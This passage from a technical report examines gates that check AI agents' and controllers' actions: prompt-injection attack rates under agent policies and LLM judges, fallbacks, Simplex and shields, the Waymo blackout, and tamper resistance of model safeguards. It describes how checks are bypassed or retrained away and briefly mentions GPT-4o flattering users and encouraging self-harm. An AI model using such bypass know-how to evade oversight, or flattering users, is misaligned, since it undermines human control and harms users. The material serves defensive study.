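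Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent and asking whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal, rather than by counting attacks on a running agent. As in the setwise test, the number of tries doesn't matter. By this measure, policies from four different models blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, while a simpler gate that only listed the permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, the policies blocked 65% and the simpler gate 32%. These figures could be somewhat high because the researchers relied partly on a language model and their own judgement to find permitted attacks, and may have missed some.

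With Sapien, the agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a gate. Some refusals came from wrong guesses about the data, for example when a policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" but the database contained "London Luxury". The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time. AgentSpec's checks take a few milliseconds because people or a model have written the rules beforehand.

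How much a gate reduces task completion depends at least as much on the policy as on the enforcement mechanism. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares two policies on AgentDojo using the same enforcement software. An agent completed 62.5% of its tasks under a policy that tracked where data came from, and 33.2% under the stricter information-flow policy of Fides.

### Between the check and the action

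Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the action runs, as with the insurance claim whose estimated loss rose after approval. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Suppose a gate confirms that an invoice names the supplier's usual bank account. Before the payment goes out, someone changes the account in the supplier's record. The payment software then looks up the account again and sends the money to the new one, which the gate never checked.

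If relevant changes happen at random about once an hour, the chance of one during a ten-second gap between the check and the action is about 0.3%. Shortening the gap to ten milliseconds reduces this to about 0.0003%. But the changes may not be random. A component that can edit the record could do so just after the check, and then even a very short gap might be enough.

In software, developers can close the gap between the check and the action by making them a single indivisible step. A database can lock a record, test the condition, make the change and release the record, so that nothing else can alter it in between. The gate can also pass on the exact value it checked, such as an account number, instead of an instruction to pay the account on file. Where neither is possible, the gate should repeat the check immediately before the action.

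*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports tests of small programs that check a tool's arguments and the current state of the database just before an agent changes anything. When these checks have accurate, current information, they can increase the number of tasks the agent completes, because they block forbidden changes that can silently corrupt the records and make the rest of the task impossible.

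Checking immediately before the action doesn't help if the gate relies on old information. Sapien's refund policy compares the payment with the transactions as they were when the agent listed them. If someone cancels a transaction afterwards, the policy still permits the refund unless it also requires the agent to list the transactions again. Physical systems always have some delay of this kind. A drone flying at 10 m/s has moved 2 metres by the time a position reading is 0.2 seconds old. If it needs 10 metres to stop, its gate has to require 12 metres of clear space.

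### A live agent behind a gate

Forbidding retries would remove one way of exploiting a gate's errors, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, where the gate often refused the one action the task needed, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one. An agent's response to a refusal therefore affects both safety and usefulness, and a test on fixed examples cannot measure it.

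Ray measured it by running a small agent, a version of the open model Qwen with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo with attacks hidden in the data it read. He repeated the same 949 episodes without a gate and with two gates, each of which used a language model to score every proposed call from 0 to 100 and blocked high scores:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
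| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, blocking from 70 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, blocking from 50 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but it blocked almost four in five calls. In 560 of the episodes, set in a simulated office, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The more permissive gate caused little disruption, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant once Ray accounted for differences between the simulated settings. The two gates also had different thresholds, so their results don't show that a smaller judge is better.

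Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the other three settings and compared each one with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the more permissive gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. He attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the refusals, which changed what the agent did next. But some may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks without a gate also changed, from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second.

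His theoretical argument does not depend on those few cases. He describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have identical error rates. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Developers cannot tell the two apart from recordings made without a gate, so they cannot use such recordings to predict how well a gate will work. Unless they have a setwise guarantee, they have to test the agent with the gate in place and repeat the test when they replace the agent.

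A gate that relies on a fallible judge can block fewer harmless proposals at the same risk of a violation if it keeps a record of what it refused. In a small model Ray constructed, the agent makes a second proposal after a refusal, and the judge always gives this proposal the same low score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the refused one had a high score, but only 2% of the time if it had a low score. To keep the risk of a violation at 5%, a gate with one fixed threshold must block an average of 1.14 harmless proposals per episode. A gate that uses the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one that also uses the earlier score blocks 0.55.

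## What happens after the gate refuses

The fifth premise of the separation argument is that whatever follows a refusal is safe. Whether this holds depends mostly on what the system is doing at the time. If a gate stops a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, the customer has to look them up elsewhere. If a gate shuts down the only controller of an aircraft in flight or a car on a motorway, the vehicle keeps moving with nothing steering it, so something else has to be ready to take over before the gate refuses.

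Even a chatbot cannot always stop safely partway through a task. A bank's chatbot might move a customer's savings with two commands, a withdrawal from one account and a deposit into another. If the gate permits the withdrawal but refuses the deposit, the money is in neither account. The gate should therefore decide on both commands together, or the bank's software should be able to reverse the withdrawal.

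### Kinds of fallback

What the system does after a refusal is its fallback. The main kinds need different things in order to be safe:

| Fallback | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the component | A chatbot ends the conversation | Nothing depends on its next action, and no task is half finished |
| Withhold one action | A drug pump refuses a further dose | Doing nothing at that moment is safe |
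| Reduce authority | A car may use only slow roads | The remaining actions are safe, and the system can get from its present state to the restricted mode |
| Switch controller | A simple autopilot replaces a learned one | The simple controller can cope with the current state and doesn't share the fault |
| Hand over to a person | A driver takes the wheel | The person is available, understands the situation and has time to act |

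The drug pump example comes from Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. After surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's decisions. Refusing a dose may leave the patient in pain, but giving an extra one could be fatal.

A regulator can also reduce a system's authority. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to stop driving on the state's freeways. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters". This restriction is easy to apply to cars that haven't set off, but a car already on the freeway still has to drive to an exit.

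Designers can prepare several fallbacks for one component. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a neural network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. If a monitor finds a fault, the aircraft could switch to dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its last known position, speed and heading. It could also stop and contact a remote operator. Dead reckoning is suitable only for a short time because its errors accumulate, and the aircraft can stop only because it is on the ground.

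### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a design from the 1990s for using a controller that nobody can verify. Sha introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items, and set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time and a simple check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the system is never much slower than the slow program.

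A vehicle can't use quite the same method, because it is often impossible to tell whether a single steering command is correct. It is easier to calculate whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying out the command. Simplex therefore works as follows:

1. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned component, proposes each command.
2. A simple controller stands by. Engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe from any state in a known set, the recoverable region.
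3. Before a command takes effect, a monitor works out which states the system could reach by the time of the next check.
4. If all of those states are in the recoverable region, the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

If the system starts in the recoverable region, each permitted command keeps it there until the next check. The monitor therefore always hands over control while the simple controller can still recover the system. This holds for any high-performance controller, as the separation argument requires.

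Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives the best performance. Its secondary controller is based on the one for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary one can keep it stable, so that the secondary one is a reliable backup. This restriction sacrifices some performance, because it rules out conditions that the normal controller could handle but the secondary one could not.

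The simple controller and the monitor must also be protected from faults in the complex software, run on time, and work correctly despite all the faults the designers consider. Ariane 5's standby unit failed the last requirement because it had the same software as the active unit.

The design must also specify when the high-performance controller regains control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional version it never does, and proposes returning control to a neural network and retraining it after its unsafe commands. If control returns as soon as the system is back within its limits, the component may repeat the same mistake, and the system will keep switching between the two controllers. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the system might switch to the simple controller when an obstacle is less than 60 metres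 ahead and switch back only when the road is clear for 80 metres.

### Braking before the limit

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) approaches an obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². If *v* is the speed, *r* the delay before the brakes act and *c* the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

*vr* + *v*²/(2*c*).

Without any delay, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the sensors, computer and brakes together take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the gate checks every 0.1 seconds. The worst-case delay is then 0.6 seconds, during which the car travels 12 metres.

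The gate must also allow for the component accelerating during the delay. At 3 m/s², the car would reach 21.8 m/s before the brakes took effect:

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| The brakes act at once | 40 m |
| The brakes act after 0.6 s, at constant speed | 52 m |
| The component accelerates during the delay | 60 m |
| The same on a wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 92 m |

With a threshold of 40 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h even if the component did not accelerate. The gate has to intervene at 60 metres on a dry road and at 92 metres on a wet one. If it cannot detect whether the road is wet, it has to use 92 metres everywhere.

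Waiting to see whether a fault persists adds to the delay. One of the alarms proposed by He and colleagues goes off when the aircraft's heading is more than 10 degrees off and does not return to within 8 degrees in about ten seconds. This avoids alarms about brief disturbances, but an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees drifts almost 9 metres sideways in that time. The designer has to include that distance in the safety margin.

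### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this design into a standard practice for aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, covers functions that have not gone through the usual aviation design process, including machine learning. A safety monitor watches the function or the aircraft and, when necessary, switches to a recovery function, which can be a person.

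F3269 distinguishes the predefined bounds from the monitor's trigger threshold. The bounds mark the edge of acceptable behaviour, and any violation of them counts as a failure of the safety system. Designers derive the threshold from the bounds. In the braking example, the bound is the obstacle and the threshold is 60 metres before it. This distinction makes it harder to defend a gate that detects every breach but reacts too late.

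Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind this edition, which some of them helped to draft. For every condition in which the complex function operates, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they have to add it or forbid operation in those conditions. The permitted operating conditions therefore depend on the recovery function as well as the complex function. For example, a learned autopilot that flies well in strong wind is not allowed to operate in those conditions if its recovery function cannot keep the aircraft safe.

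One example is a German study of low-altitude cargo flights. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the safety system ends the flight so that the aircraft cannot reach a populated area. This may destroy the aircraft, but it protects people because the permitted area is unpopulated, whereas the same fallback would be dangerous over a city.

In another example, a learned autopilot has two layers of fallback. A recovery function intervenes if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can still disengage the autopilot and fly manually. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same basic arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, with a monitor and a verified safe controller beneath the learned one.

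### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which actions work well. Researchers call a gate that blocks or replaces the software's unsafe actions a shield. They can compute one from a model of the environment. They start with all the states that break no rule, then remove any state in which every available action could lead to a violation or to a state already removed. They repeat this until there is nothing more to remove. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

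For example, suppose a cart can change its speed by at most one cell per step. At a speed of 2 with no free cells ahead, it will crash, because it must move at least one cell in the next step. The first round removes this state. At a speed of 3 with two free cells ahead, the cart can slow to 2 and use both cells, but this takes it to the removed state. The second round therefore removes the speed-3 state too, although the crash is still two steps away, so at a speed of 3 the cart needs at least three free cells.

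The remaining states form a recoverable region like the one in Simplex. The shield also suits setwise certification because it determines all the permitted actions before checking a proposal. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the environment is, and at least one action must always remain available.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, show that a count of prevented violations can be misleading. They tested a simpler shield, with hand-written rules, on six simulated robot-arm tasks. It reduced violations by 98% to 100% on the five one-arm tasks and by 34.9% on the two-arm task, but largely by discarding the robot's entire action, and the robots completed none of the tasks.

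The shield had two faults. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the space where the arm needed to work. They had also failed to connect the arm's position to the shield, so the shield used the centre of that zone as the arm's position and blocked every action. After they supplied the real position, the shield still blocked 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task, and the success rate remained zero.

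The experiment gives little evidence of how much useful work the shield prevented, because in the repeated test only one task had a trained controller that ever succeeded without the shield, and its success rate was 2%. The result mainly shows that the original evaluation was inadequate, because it recorded violations but not completed tasks. Qin and colleagues suggest checking that the shield permits a movement known to be good and that it receives the robot's actual position, which would have exposed the faults.

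### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic. The cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they would occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some of the cars.

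Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to California's Public Utilities Commission. A car that asked for confirmation waited until someone answered. This caused no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above normal. Some cars stayed stopped at intersections, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended service.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. The company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. These figures overstate the effect of the confirmation step because they include stops caused by congestion and other drivers. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the component could usually do the task for which it requested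 confirmation.

The confirmation step was a gate that let a car proceed only once a person had agreed, and the fallback was to wait. Waiting a few seconds at a stop line is harmless, but the power cut led many cars to request confirmation at about the same time, all from the same group of people. Waymo said at a hearing that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any given time for its entire fleet, CBS News reported in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*.

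If each request takes 30 seconds, seventy workers can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than four minutes. Under normal conditions, the same system might answer almost immediately, so a test with one car and one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem.

The stopped cars also affected other people. CBS News reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative conceded that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Stanford CIS, a centre for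 internet law and policy, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have had to move first. Moving cars in the right order is difficult if the fallback treats each car separately.

CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Waymo does not mention this in its accounts and attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both could have contributed. More staff would shorten a backlog of requests, but a car without a connection needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as pulling over.

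Waymo changed its cars and procedures so that it can mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden increase in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but they don't ensure that enough people will be available in a different emergency. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations.

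Standing still for too long can also become a problem. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### The cost of false blocks

Whether a gate prevents more harm than it causes depends on how harmful the fallback is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 proposals are unsafe, with *a* = 10% and *b* = 5%. The gate stops 90 unsafe proposals and 4,995 safe ones, so the system uses its fallback 5,085 times. If every refusal does the same amount of harm, the gate is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does at least 57 times as much. A gate that makes a chatbot decline to answer will often meet this requirement easily, but one that makes a car stop in a busy intersection may not.

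The fallback can also be nearly harmless when *b* is high. Qin and colleagues tested another gate, which compared each retrained version of a robot's skills with the version already in use. It rejected all twelve deliberately damaged versions, but also 22.5% of the others. After each rejection the robot kept its old version. This meant some lost improvement and extra testing, but nothing stopped working.

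The number of refusals can depend heavily on the chosen limit. In a flight simulator, He and colleagues varied how far the taxiing aircraft could stray from the centre line before a run counted as a failure. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, about half failed with 40 feet, and none failed with 50 feet. A gate with the strictest limit would interrupt almost every journey, which would create strong pressure to relax it. But if the limit were too wide, the aircraft could leave the runway before the gate reacted.

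People also learn to dismiss warnings. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of these overrides may have been justified, because the doctor often knew something the software did not. Still, a gate that lets its user override any refusal may provide much less protection than its measured *a* suggests.

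Waymo's changes are a more deliberate loosening. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and after the power cut it wanted its cars to cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is sensible if the requests rarely prevented a mistake. Judging that requires knowing how often remote workers told a car not to proceed, which Waymo's account of the power cut does not include.

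A person can be a good fallback for a decision that can wait, such as an unusual payment. A driver in a moving vehicle is harder to rely on, especially if the automation has worked for hours and the driver has stopped paying attention. In the braking example, if the car holds a constant speed until it brakes, a driver who takes five seconds to respond needs 140 metres to stop, while the automatic system needs 52 metres.

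UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally begins to stop after at least ten seconds. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds. This delay is acceptable for a planned exit or a gradual change in the weather. But if the gate refuses because the system can no longer drive safely, the car needs an immediate automatic fallback, since waiting for the driver would leave the same system driving for another ten seconds.

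Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider must decide what it means for each system. For software that screens job applications, it may be enough to stop producing scores and keep the applications for a person to read.

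An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars and aircraft largely remain under their own rules, so the stop requirement in Article 14 does not apply directly to the vehicles that are hardest to stop safely.

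## Tamper resistance when someone else runs the machine

The sixth premise of the separation argument is that nobody can remove or deceive the gate. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can largely rely on this, because customers only send requests and receive answers. The premise is much harder to rely on when the model runs on someone else's machine. Whether the gate survives then depends mostly on whether it is in ordinary code, in the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), or in hardware or a remote service that holds something the model needs.

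| Where the gate is | Who can change it | What an unauthorised user lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code beside the model | Anyone who controls the machine | Nothing |
| The model's weights | Anyone who has a copy and can retrain it | Some of the weights, or an ability that the developer tried to remove |
| Protected hardware or a remote service | Whoever manages the keys, or can break the hardware | A key, a licence or part of the model |

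### Code beside the model

Suppose a developer sells a hospital a model that reads X-rays. The contract permits its use on one server until the end of the year, and the developer supplies a program that checks the server's serial number and the date before it loads the weights. The hospital's administrators can keep using the model in January by deleting the check, setting the clock back, or loading the weights with a different program. None of this requires them to understand the model. The no-bypass condition also fails, because the owner of a machine can always add a way to run the model without the check.

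In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers can release useful filters with such a model, but users can trivially disable them. Developers also can't recall a bad version. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

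A check in ordinary code fails only against people with full control of the machine. It can still constrain the component itself or a user without administrator rights.

### What the obfuscation theorem rules out

The developer could try to hide the check by obfuscating the program, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The strongest form would turn the program into a virtual black box, so that people could efficiently work out nothing from its code that they couldn't also work out by running it on inputs of their choice. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method achieves this for every program.

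The counterexample by Barak and colleagues uses two long secret numbers, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run C will almost certainly never try α, so they see only 0s and can't construct a program for which D returns 1. But anyone who has C's code can give it to D, which then returns 1. Scrambling the code makes no difference, because D only has to run it. Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program whose code always reveals something that people can't learn just by running it.

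The theorem rules out an obfuscation method that works for every program, but a method may still work for some programs. Under suitable assumptions, for example, cryptographers can hide the password in a simple password check. The same paper also defined a weaker goal, that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have since achieved this under widely studied assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the hospital could find the date check in an obfuscated program.

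Even successful obfuscation would not ensure that the model runs only under the developer's conditions. It would have to cover the weights as well as the check, because the hospital could load separately stored weights into another program, but obfuscation methods with security proofs are far too slow for a large neural network. The hospital also supplies the date and the serial number, so even a perfectly obfuscated program that reads the hospital's clock would still run in January if the clock were set to December.

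### Locks inside the weights

A usage lock makes a model useless to anyone without a key. The key here is a set of weights that the developer has removed, rather than a cryptographic key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, present a lock called AdaLoc, which works as follows:

1. For each neuron in a layer, add up the absolute values of its weights.
2. Select the 5% of neurons with the highest totals. The positions and values of their weights form the key.
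3. Set those weights to zero in the copy that leaves the developer.
4. To unlock the model, write the original values back.
5. To adapt the model to a new task, retrain only the weights in the key and send authorised users the new values.

The last step is meant to solve a problem with older locks, which can stop working when developers retrain the model for a new purpose. Wang and colleagues adapted an image classifier to CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and measured its accuracy with and without the key:

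| Lock | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% |

Guessing would give 1%, so AdaLoc's lock survived the update and the others did not. Restricting updates to the key reduced accuracy only slightly on most image tasks. The paper claims that authorised models matched or exceeded full retraining on every benchmark, but its results include exceptions. On a test of sentiment in tweets, the language model DeBERTa reached 66.2% with AdaLoc and 74.5% with full retraining.

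The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the lock. Removing the largest 5% of the weights in each of *L* layers multiplies the main term in an upper limit on the output's variance by at most 0.95^*L*, or 0.36 for 20 layers. This doesn't show that the model becomes useless, because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change which one is highest. The evidence that the lock works therefore comes from the experiments.

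Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and change every weight in the locked copy, knows the model's design and has a limited amount of suitable data. In their test, the attacker retrained the locked model with up to 20% of the original kind of data. The best recovered accuracy was 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST (the last two have ten classes each). These results are hard to interpret because the test probably didn't include the strongest attack. A fifth of CIFAR-10's training set is 10,000 labelled pictures, and an ordinary network trained on those from scratch would classify far more than a quarter of new pictures correctly, so an attacker could do better by discarding the locked weights.

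The tests covered only models that classify images and text, although a lock is more valuable for a model that is too expensive to train again, such as a large language model. They also covered only one kind of recovery, and for others the paper relies on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker. The analysis does not cover attackers who exploit their knowledge of how AdaLoc selects the key, even though the zeros in the locked copy show which weights are missing.

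AdaLoc also doesn't restrain customers who have the key. If the hospital can write the missing values into ordinary memory, it has a complete model that it can copy and use after the contract ends. Wang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the key in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the hardware protects from the machine's operator. They say a typical device has about 10 MB of protected memory available. The key for their largest image classifier, with about 60 million weights, would take up 6 MB at two bytes per value. The key for a language model with 8 billion weights would take up 800 MB, so the lock would need a server with much more protected memory.

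### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Open-weight developers can't withhold a key, because they want everyone to be able to run the model. Some instead try to train safeguards into the weights that survive later changes. These safeguards don't test a precondition, but they are among the few restrictions that come with every copy of the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced an early method called TAR, which simulates harmful changes during training so that the model learns to resist them.

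Tamper-resistance methods have performed much worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own tests. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to harmful retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested the safeguards, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that retraining sufficiently laborious.

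*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of modification. It scored responses to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. It considered only modifications that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74 on harmful requests.

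TAR lowered the worst score of one model by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Of this loss, 0.08 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models each, and none withstood the full set of modifications without a large loss of ability. Some helped against a much weaker modification. One, after tuning, reduced a model's score under that modification from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same tuning gave little protection against full-strength modification.

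Most of these models had at most 8 billion parameters, although two larger ones were no more resistant. The tests also covered only models trained to refuse. As a different approach, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes removing dangerous material from the training data to prevent the model from learning it. Casper and colleagues report that models filtered this way can resist thousands of steps of retraining. They add that this much retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although an attacker would also need suitable data. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in a document.

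Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a developer cannot certify a model as tamper-resistant just by showing that it contains no harmful information when released. Two models can behave identically and contain the same information, yet one can relearn much faster. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same output for every input, but a small training step changes the output about 5,000 times as much for the second pair, because the step's effect is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

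Rosati and colleagues construct a model that contains no harmful information by either of their two measures, yet recovers the removed ability in a single training step. A developer therefore has to measure how a model responds to retraining, and can't infer this from the information it contains. They built this example to prove a point, so it doesn't show that real filtered models recover as quickly.

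### Withholding the key until the machine proves itself

The hospital's developer has a better option than hiding a check or training a restriction into the model, which is to encrypt the weights and withhold the key. A remote service releases the key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* and related documentation from the chip maker describe such a system for models on customers' premises. Filling in some general details, it works as follows:

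1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital. A key-release service keeps the decryption key.
2. The hospital's server starts a protected virtual machine. As it starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character, and these hashes are called measurements.
3. The processor signs the measurements with a key that the operator cannot read. The graphics processor (GPU), which will run the model, supplies a signed report of its own. A fresh random number from the service prevents the hospital from sending in old evidence.
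4. The service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the developer's policy, which lists the approved hardware, software and settings.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected machine.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests.

If the administrators delete the date check from the program, its hash changes, so the evidence no longer matches the policy and the service withholds the key. They are left with an encrypted file they can't use, whereas deleting the check from ordinary code would leave them with a working model.

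The protection also covers the program while it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the protected machine's memory with keys the server's operating system never has, and detects tampering with it. The links between the processor and the GPUs are encrypted too. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encrypted path slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

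NVIDIA's documentation specifies what each party has to be trusted with:

| Party | Others rely on it for | It should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved software | Access to the customer's systems and stored data |
| Customer who owns the data | Deciding which data may enter and what the logs may keep | Readable weights or their keys |
| Operator of the machine | Keeping the service available and starting it correctly | Readable weights, keys or decrypted memory |
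| Supplier of the security software | Correct measurements, updates and enforcement of key release | The keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Key-release authority | Applying the policy correctly and keeping records | Control of the machine, by default |

The hospital is both the customer and the operator here. It can use the model without showing the developer its patients' X-rays or seeing the weights. The hospital and the developer need to agree on the approved software, the permitted network connections and the rules for releasing the key. Both must also rely on the chip makers, whose signatures are the basis of all the evidence.

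Smaller devices need variations on this design. *Tessera* (2026) encrypts a model's key so that only one particular chip can decrypt it, and that chip releases the key only to one approved application. *Amulet* (2025) decrypts a model inside a device's protected area, then disguises the weights so that an unprotected GPU can do most of the calculation.

A manufacturer may also want the reverse restriction, that a device runs only approved models. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) hides a signature in a language model's layers, and the device's protected area checks randomly chosen layers for it while the model runs. If the signature is wrong, the device blocks the model. If someone has altered one of 32 layers and the device checks four at a time, a single check has an 87.5% chance (28/32) of missing the change, but the chance that 50 checks all miss it is about 0.1%. At one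 check every 50 tokens (words or parts of words), 50 checks take 2,500 tokens. The design assumes that the device's operating system is trustworthy, so it is better suited to stopping a dishonest reseller than an owner who can take over the operating system.

Developers can also use a split deployment, which keeps part of the model permanently out of the customer's reach. Some layers run on the customer's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can refuse to run its part. Casper and colleagues note that this adds delays and that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model the developer would have to withhold. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but in practice existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

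### What attested key release leaves open

Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is trustworthy. NVIDIA says its design does not cover threats such as a malicious program supplied by the model provider, faults in the software that runs the model, or an application that records confidential data in its own logs. A corrupt administrator at the key-release service could also approve the wrong machine.

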